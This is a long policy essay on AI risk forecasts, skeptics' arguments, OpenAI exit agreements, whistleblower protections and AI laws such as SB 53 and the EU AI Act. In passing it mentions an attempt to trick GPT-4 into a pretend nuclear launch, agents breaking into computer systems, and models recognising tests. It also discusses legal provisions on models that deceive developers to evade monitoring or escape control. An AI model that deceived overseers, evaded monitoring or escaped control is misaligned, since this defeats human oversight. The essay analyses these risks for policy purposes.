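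Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, largely accepts that the estimates are rough. But she replies in the FAQ that governments cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on a guess about its effects. She also thinks the survey refutes the reassuring claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This is the most defensible use of the numbers. They justify investigating the danger, but they cannot show how much money or delay avoiding it would be worth.

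Knowing how to build AI may not make someone good at forecasting what it will do. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version of the survey paper, cite a 2022 study that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The superforecasters' record deserves some weight, but it comes from questions that resolve within a few years.

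At least one broad group of experts has already underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best model to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The institute soon concluded from new results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

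More worried forecasters have sometimes done better. The research group Epoch AI examined predictions for 2025 from forecasters, three-quarters of whom put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10 percent. The forecasters' median predictions on tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. That is a reason to take their expectations about capabilities seriously, but predicting a test score a year ahead is much easier than predicting whether humanity will survive.

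### The skeptics' case

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known researcher to reject their warnings. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent, according to Field. He thinks that human-level intelligence requires an internal model of the physical world and that language models lack one. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds AI systems with such a model.

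One of his arguments is that a language model is more likely to go wrong the longer its answer gets. The model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model cannot recover from them. An answer of n tokens then stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. Even if e is 1 percent, a 500-token answer would stay on course less than 1 percent of the time.

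The formula is right, but its assumptions no longer describe the best systems. An agent that runs its own code can see that it has failed and try again. OpenAI's agents already complete jobs that last hours, though often with some human help. LeCun may still be right that human-level intelligence will require a different design, but a system can be dangerous without reaching that level.

LeCun also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and that engineers will make AI safe by improving it step by step, as they did with jet engines. The standard reply to the first point is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for many goals, so a system could seek it without desiring it for its own sake. How strongly this applies to real systems is an empirical question. On the second point, engineers could learn from jet crashes because the damage from each crash was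 limited, while the damage from an advanced AI failure might not be.

Andrew Ng, who cofounded the research team Google Brain, objects that nobody has convincingly described how AI could cause human extinction. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he gave GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war and tried to trick the model into using it, for instance by asking it to cut carbon emissions and telling it that humans were the main cause, but it never did.

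Ng is right to ask for a mechanism, and many warnings do not give one. But GPT-4 was a poor agent, and failing to provoke bad behavior cannot show that a model will always behave well. Agents have since broken into other companies' computer systems, which is far less serious than extinction but a more specific danger than the killer robots discussed in 2015.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues in part that much of the work of improving AI also makes it safer, because a model that looks up facts and checks its reasoning before answering is both more useful and safer. In January 2026 he complained that constant talk of doom was scaring people away from investing in such improvements. His argument is good for fabrication and other simple errors, but much weaker for misalignment, because more capable models are also better at recognizing when they are being tested.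 Nvidia also profits when companies build AI faster, so Huang's reassurance deserves as much scrutiny as the warnings from Anthropic, which has its own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology." They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around it. Similarly, a new AI model changes little until companies build products with it and organizations learn to use them. Hospitals and other safety-critical institutions move especially slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators oversee these institutions. This slow pace gives people time to find failures before they hand important decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would also rely less on making the model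 trustworthy and more on ordinary safeguards around it, such as monitoring, limited access and automatic shutoffs.

Their account explains why impressive test scores have often had modest effects on the economy. It applies less well to a company that uses AI to develop more AI, since the company needs no customers and can adopt a new model the day training ends. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and four expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders would have little chance to discover failures gradually.

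In 11 of the 25 interviews, researchers said computing power could limit progress even there, because an AI system that proposes a thousand experiments still has to run them. Several also doubted that AI would soon learn to tell which ideas are worth testing. One of the company researchers expected gradual change and objected to describing automated AI research as something that "one day somebody will try" and suddenly get working.

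## OpenAI staff departures and the right to warn the public

When a company keeps a model for internal use, almost no one but its employees can warn others about it. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose their shares. OpenAI soon dropped those terms. California and the European Union have since extended legal protection to AI whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger in their own organization, and a bill to protect them is before Congress. All of these measures work better for an employee who has seen a rule broken than for one who fears a danger that nobody has measured.

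### The resignations of May 2024

Jan Leike jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" for quite some time before he quit. His most checkable complaint was about computing power. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team, but according to Lawfare, Leike wrote that his researchers had struggled in recent months to get what they needed.

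The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had announced his departure days earlier and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial." OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work to other research groups. The two leaders had left with opposite messages about the company, and outsiders soon had a reason to discount friendly farewells from OpenAI staff in general.

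### The exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff largely in equity, which employees earn over time. Kelsey Piper of Vox saw the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. As quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Piper reported that it barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. OpenAI's exit documents also contained a provision for canceling equity they had already earned.

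Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He kept the money because OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, but he could not have known that would happen when he refused. That makes his refusal one of the more convincing signs of sincerity in this history.

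Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then obtained documents with equity terms that Altman and other executives had reportedly signed, though a signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the terms. Gizmodo noted that some employees had only a week to decide. It matters little that OpenAI never carried out the threat, because the threat could discourage criticism without being carried out. OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it and removed such promises from its standard exit paperwork.

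### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

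The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues." They made four requests of the companies:

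1. Stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop punishing critics through their vested pay.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization.
3. Let staff raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

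The fourth request was the most contentious because it would let an individual employee judge when the other processes had failed. But the signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous process first, once it existed.

That October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The policy prohibited retaliation but described AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies, which left out dangers that no rule yet covered (OpenAI, 2024). A later version puts AI safety concerns in a separate section from misconduct. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) called this the most comprehensive policy of any frontier company. AIWI had advised OpenAI on the revision, so it was partly assessing its own suggestions. Anthropic had no public policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's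 *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but The Information reported that Anthropic took similar steps before OpenAI's update.

### The securities complaint and the Senate hearing

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor-protection law and pays awards for useful tips. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that OpenAI's contracts could have exposed workers to penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and required them to give up their right to awards.

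The SEC was a shrewd choice of regulator because one of its rules forbids companies to impede reports to the commission, even if nobody stays silent as a result. Releasing a poorly tested model broke no obvious law, so the whistleblowers could report the restrictions on their speech as illegal, but not the danger they wanted to talk about. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to OpenAI about the agreements and later introduced the federal whistleblower bill.

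A Senate subcommittee heard from insiders on September 17. Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board fired Altman and he returned within days. Toner (2024) told the senators in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that at some companies the launch date determined how much safety work could be "crammed in beforehand," and that internal guardrails were fragile "when money is on the line." She named no particular launch in the written testimony, so the senators could not easily check the claim.

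William Saunders, who signed the June letter, had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also thought it plausible that AI able to do most human jobs could arrive in as little as three years. A regulator with access to OpenAI's records could have confirmed or refuted the security claim, but no inspection could settle the forecast.

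Both witnesses wanted legal protection for employees who raise safety concerns. They also wanted outside audits or tests, which would make the government less dependent on employees risking their careers to speak up.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

In an ordinary whistleblower case, an employee sees the employer break a law, reports it to an agency that enforces that law, and can sue if the employer retaliates. California's general statute works this way, and it protects an employee who is mistaken but had reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke a law.

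Whistleblower laws that protect reports of illegal conduct apply only when someone might have broken a law. In 2024 no US statute required a company to check, before releasing a new model, whether it could help make biological weapons. An employee who reported a missing check was therefore not reporting a violation. No agency had a clear duty to investigate, and firing the employee would not have been illegal retaliation under these laws.

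Some laws also protect reports of danger. The statute for federal employees, for instance, covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. This standard works for many known risks. A nurse who finds contaminated instruments can name the hazard and the patients it threatens. But an AI researcher who believes testing stopped too soon often cannot name a specific danger, because the missing tests were meant to find out whether there was one.

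Lawmakers can partly solve this by requiring companies to act before any harm occurs, such as by publishing a testing plan and following it. The researcher can then report that a company didn't follow its plan without proving that the model is dangerous.

### What the newer rules protect

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, takes this approach. The European Union has extended its general Whistleblowing Directive to its AI Act, and Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add federal protection.

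| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Explicitly covers the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Still in committee in July 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees, but only some of them when no law has been broken | Employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former workers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
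| What they can report | Violations of law; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Suspected violations of the AI Act | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers, with a condition about the company's response |
| Going to the press | Not protected | Protected in limited cases | Not protected |

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the act to the authorities. Its protection for reporting a danger that does not violate the act is narrower. The danger must be a catastrophic risk, which the text published by FindLaw defines as one that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.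 Only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents can claim this narrower protection, and it is unclear how many people that includes.

In court, an employee who qualifies under the law has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter.

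LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the California law. It excludes contractors, who often do red-teaming. Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation claim if the company identifies them. Someone with only a worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no protection. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000, though the employee can also sue for damages. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the law. A California State Assembly analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from an earlier version.

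The EU's rules cover more people, and reports go to a stronger regulator. The European AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People professionally connected to a model's provider can use it to send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to demand access to models and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

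However, Koivula and Koch point out in a guide written before the change took effect that the protection requires a working relationship governed by EU law, so it would not cover a researcher in San Francisco on an American contract. They also found it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, which is where employees' warnings matter most.

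The federal bill would cover those researchers and stop companies from using confidentiality agreements against protected reports. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to a condition that the company "failed to appropriately respond" to the danger. An employee might have to prove that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could point to almost any response in its defense. The bill also doesn't cover violations of state laws, including SB 53, or staff of independent organizations that test models without a paid contract.

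The bill offers double back pay, but this may be worth less than it appears because courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it equity. If a court doubled only the non-equity half, an engineer would receive about what the job had paid.

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026, the Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026) released a broader draft AI law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a section on retaliation. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the protections it was considering.

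### An engineer who suspects that a safety test was cut short

Suppose a large AI company promises in its published safety plan to spend ten days testing whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer in California sees that the test logs for a new model end on day six and that the company is going ahead with the release. The engineer does not know whether the model is dangerous, or whether the testers had a good reason to stop.

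Under SB 53, the engineer's best case is that the company broke its promise. Large developers have to follow their published plans, so any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has not can tell the state's attorney general. The engineer does not need evidence that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

If the plan promised only "appropriate testing," the engineer would probably have to argue that the release created a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, and would need a job that qualifies for protection. The four missing days of testing would be weak support for that argument, because without them the danger could be either greater or smaller than estimated. A contractor who noticed the same gap would probably have no protection under either version of the plan.

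The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. An engineer on a European contract could report a suspected breach and, if the authorities did not respond adequately within three months, could in principle go to the press. Under the federal bill, the company might run two more days of tests and argue that it had responded appropriately.

In any of these cases, Koivula and Koch would advise getting legal help early and writing a dated, factual account of what happened. AIWI also runs a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An expert might be able to tell this engineer whether six days was long enough.

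If employees can safely report broken promises but not vague worries, a company has an incentive to promise less, because that gives them less to report. Regulators could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for the tests.

### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Anthropic nevertheless supported SB 53. Training methods are expensive to develop and easy to copy once known, and an employee worried about safety may be a poor judge of which details would help a competitor.

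Security is a stronger reason. If Saunders had publicly described OpenAI's security weaknesses before they were fixed, he might have helped someone steal GPT-4. A detailed account of how a model can help someone make a weapon could be similarly dangerous. Companies also need staff to argue frankly about whether a model is safe, and some of them will be wrong. Staff who expect their messages to appear in a newspaper may stop writing down their doubts, leaving investigators with less to examine after an accident.

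These are good reasons to restrict what employees publish, but much weaker reasons to stop them from talking to a regulator that can keep secrets. The newer rules mostly reflect this difference. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, while the EU directive allows someone to reveal a trade secret only if doing so is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. Concerns about security or trade secrets could not justify OpenAI's old exit agreement, which prohibited even criticism that revealed nothing confidential.

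### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Most insiders who have spoken publicly since then have not visibly relied on the new protections. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In February 2026 at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, some with public warnings, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, wrote that "the world is in peril."

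Two disputes concern the kind of retaliation whistleblower laws are meant to prevent. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk would not have covered her concerns about children, so to be protected she would have needed to report a violation of some law. In June a former xAI engineer sued the company in California, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. His concerns included safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

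It is unclear from these cases how often employees use the official channels, because a successful confidential report may never become public. But the cases do show that some insiders want to say things the channels were not designed for. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he criticized that company too.

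Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that competition would eventually lead it to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. This was a serious warning from someone who knew the work, but he made it publicly and described no violation or specific danger. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee who did the same.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two researchers still at Anthropic, publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both could speak under their own names largely because Anthropic tolerated it.

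## State and European laws: regulating the model or its use

Whistleblower protection works best when a company has a definite rule to break, so its strength depends heavily on which rules lawmakers write and who must follow them. Model-based rules apply to companies that train certain models, usually ones that required an enormous amount of computing. Use-based rules cover particular uses of AI systems of any size, such as screening job applicants or ranking patients.

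California's governor vetoed the best-known model-based bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because its requirements did not depend on how a system would be used. The European Union had adopted model-based rules before the veto, and California and New York have adopted them since. Legislators have delayed or cut back the main use-based rules, those of the EU and Colorado.

### What SB 1047 would have required

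State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A leading AI chip of 2024 performed roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 10,000 such chips would have needed more than nine months to reach the computing threshold. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the covered models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist."

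The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and similar harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024) describes this as a duty to determine that the model did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a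 safety incident.

California's vetoed AI safety bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

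### Employees and companies take sides

On September 9, 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They also thought companies could feasibly test for such dangers and add reasonable safeguards.

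The claim about feasibility was more useful, because the signatories knew what testing involved and some of their employers were calling the bill unworkable. Signing was also a bigger commitment than signing the 2023 extinction statement, because signatories were supporting a law that would bind their own companies, and current staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta were publicly contradicting their employers.

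Those three companies opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. This was consistent with Sam Altman's 2023 request for a federal licensing agency, which Congress had done nothing to create.

Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including that the state not penalize companies before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also said that California should probably pass it.

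Anthropic's request is reasonable for harms a company can foresee, because the threat of a penalty gives the company a reason to prevent them. That threat is less useful against a danger nobody at the company has thought of, or one that would cause more damage than the company could ever pay for.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it used the cost and amount of computing to decide which models to regulate, without considering a system's "actual risks." He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus on those uses.

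There is good evidence that small systems can do serious harm. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted in 2017. The tool had done well in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Another hospital tested a model that recommended sending home pneumonia patients who had asthma. Such patients had died less often in the training data because doctors knew they were in danger and gave them extra care. SB 1047 would not have covered either system.

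But Newsom's alternative does little about the harms the bill was meant to prevent. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will not register as a high-risk user. The danger comes from what the model can do for anyone with access, and the developer is best placed to test for that before release. A list of high-risk uses also has to be written in advance, but developers and customers keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model.

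Newsom also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them. This was somewhat misleading, because the bill's duties fell on developers and on suppliers of computing power. A café that used a large model to write its menu would have had no duties under it. Customers might still have been affected indirectly if the developer had raised its prices or withheld a model that most of them would have used harmlessly.

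The objections to the threshold imply different changes to the law. If small models can be dangerous, the law should cover more of them, but if large models mostly do harmless work, it should cover less of what they do. A law based on actual risk could satisfy both objections, but nobody could measure those risks. The amount of computing used in training is a crude substitute for measuring risk, though a company can estimate it before training starts and an auditor can check it afterward. It becomes less accurate as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

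### Model-based laws in California, New York and the EU

Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and still applies regardless of how customers use a model. Most of the bill's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

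These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. But unlike SB 1047, the law does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Newsom therefore seems to have cared more about the burden on developers than about the criteria for which models were covered, although the experts he appointed after the veto had also recommended a law based on transparency.

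The legislature partly conceded his point about smaller models, acknowledging in SB 53 that they may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought the two closer. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

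The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, combines the two approaches. As the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains, the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European AI Office can fine companies that break these rules and order them to withdraw a model from the market.

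| Law | What it covers | Harm it addresses | Time to report an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
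| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risk, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Models above 10^25 operations, and others that the European Commission designates | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
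| EU rules for high-risk systems | Systems used in eight listed areas, or in certain regulated products | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Systems that materially influence decisions about people in seven areas | Unfavorable decisions on jobs, housing, loans, care and similar matters | None | $20,000 per violation |

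A company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could owe $300 million in fines under the European rules but only $1 million for each violation of SB 53. For a company that size, California's fine matters mainly because of the bad publicity.

SB 53 also requires developers to report the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed several categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. One important exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside of a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But a model that escaped and was caught in time might never be reported. That is a serious loss, because near misses are among the few ways to learn about an unknown risk before it kills anyone.

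### The use-based laws arrive late

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk they posed. The European Parliament and the member states' governments later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

The high-risk category covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, its provider must assess and reduce its risks, use good data, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them without changing them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that most now start on December 2, 2027, and the rest in August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing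 rules that demand too much of high-risk systems.

Colorado retreated further, replacing its 2024 AI law without ever implementing it. That law would have required companies to manage the risks of their systems and assess their impact, duties that Lathrop GPM says businesses criticized as too broad. The governor signed the narrower replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026. It mostly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them. People can also ask for human review when a decision goes against them, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

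xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and enforcement was still suspended in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The duties in the new version start on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce wants the start delayed by at least a year or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues on the Chamber's behalf that the promise does not bind future enforcement and that the state has not calculated what its rules would cost.

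Laws regulating how AI is used, which Newsom preferred in 2024, have been slower to arrive than laws regulating the models themselves, like the bill he vetoed. Use-based rules may be harder to put into effect partly because they bind so many organizations. SB 53 directly affects a handful of wealthy developers, while a rule on hiring software affects almost any employer that buys it.

### One model in three settings

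Suppose a California company with annual revenue of $5 billion trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it in the United States and Europe. A hospital uses the model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and a utility uses it to help run a power grid. The company's researchers use a newer version that nobody outside the company can access to design the next model. SB 53 covers the company in all three cases, but not necessarily everything that could go wrong.

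If a hospital's AI model ranks a patient with sepsis too low and the patient dies, SB 53 probably doesn't require anyone to report the hospital's mistake, because a wrong answer is not a loss of control and one death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The EU lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so a European hospital will eventually have much stronger protection. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a hospital would take on the duties of a provider if it adapted a general chatbot for triage itself. But those duties don't apply until at least December 2027.

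The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* includes health care among its seven areas but exempts providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from nearly all of its requirements. HIPAA covers most hospitals. A covered hospital would have to give patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, though it could still be liable for discrimination, and malpractice law would still apply. The bill also exempts medical devices overseen by the federal Food and Drug Administration. It therefore gives people more information about a model that rejects their rental application than about one that decides how long they wait in an emergency room. Wilson (2026) reports in *Dozens of New Colorado Laws Went Into Effect Yesterday* that a separate Colorado law on AI in health care settings took effect in August.

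Colorado's law does not apply to AI used to run a power grid, because operating a grid is not a decision about an individual consumer. The EU classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity. That would probably cover a model that can disconnect power lines, but perhaps not one that only forecasts demand.

SB 53 requires the developer to consider whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, but it defines catastrophe narrowly. If a bad command from the model caused a blackout that killed 60 people, the death toll would be high enough, but the incident would also have to involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime. A mistaken command that an operator approved would not qualify. Reliability regulators would still examine the mistake because they oversee grid operators,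 but SB 53 would add little to that review.

California's law is the strongest of the three in regulating a developer's own research. The developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

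The public will not see those summaries, because they are exempt from California's public records law. The company also does not have to publish a report on the newer model until it releases the model to outsiders. Colorado's law excludes systems developed and used internally or purely for research. The EU's rules mostly depend on a company putting a model on the European market, and it is unclear how far they apply to a model used only inside the company.

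A regulator with only use-based rules would therefore have almost no information about the third case, while one with only SB 53 would have few rules that apply to the first two. The approaches complement each other, but as of December 2026 only the model-based rules are in force for European hospitals and utilities.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

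Congress then tried a narrower approach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording seems to threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act much more than Colorado's law, because they regulate models while Colorado's regulates their use. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's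 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. California's SB 53 already allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule. Before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in two large states might be harder for Congress to override. Such laws could also make a national standard easier to write, because companies would already be following something close to one.

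### Acting before the evidence is in

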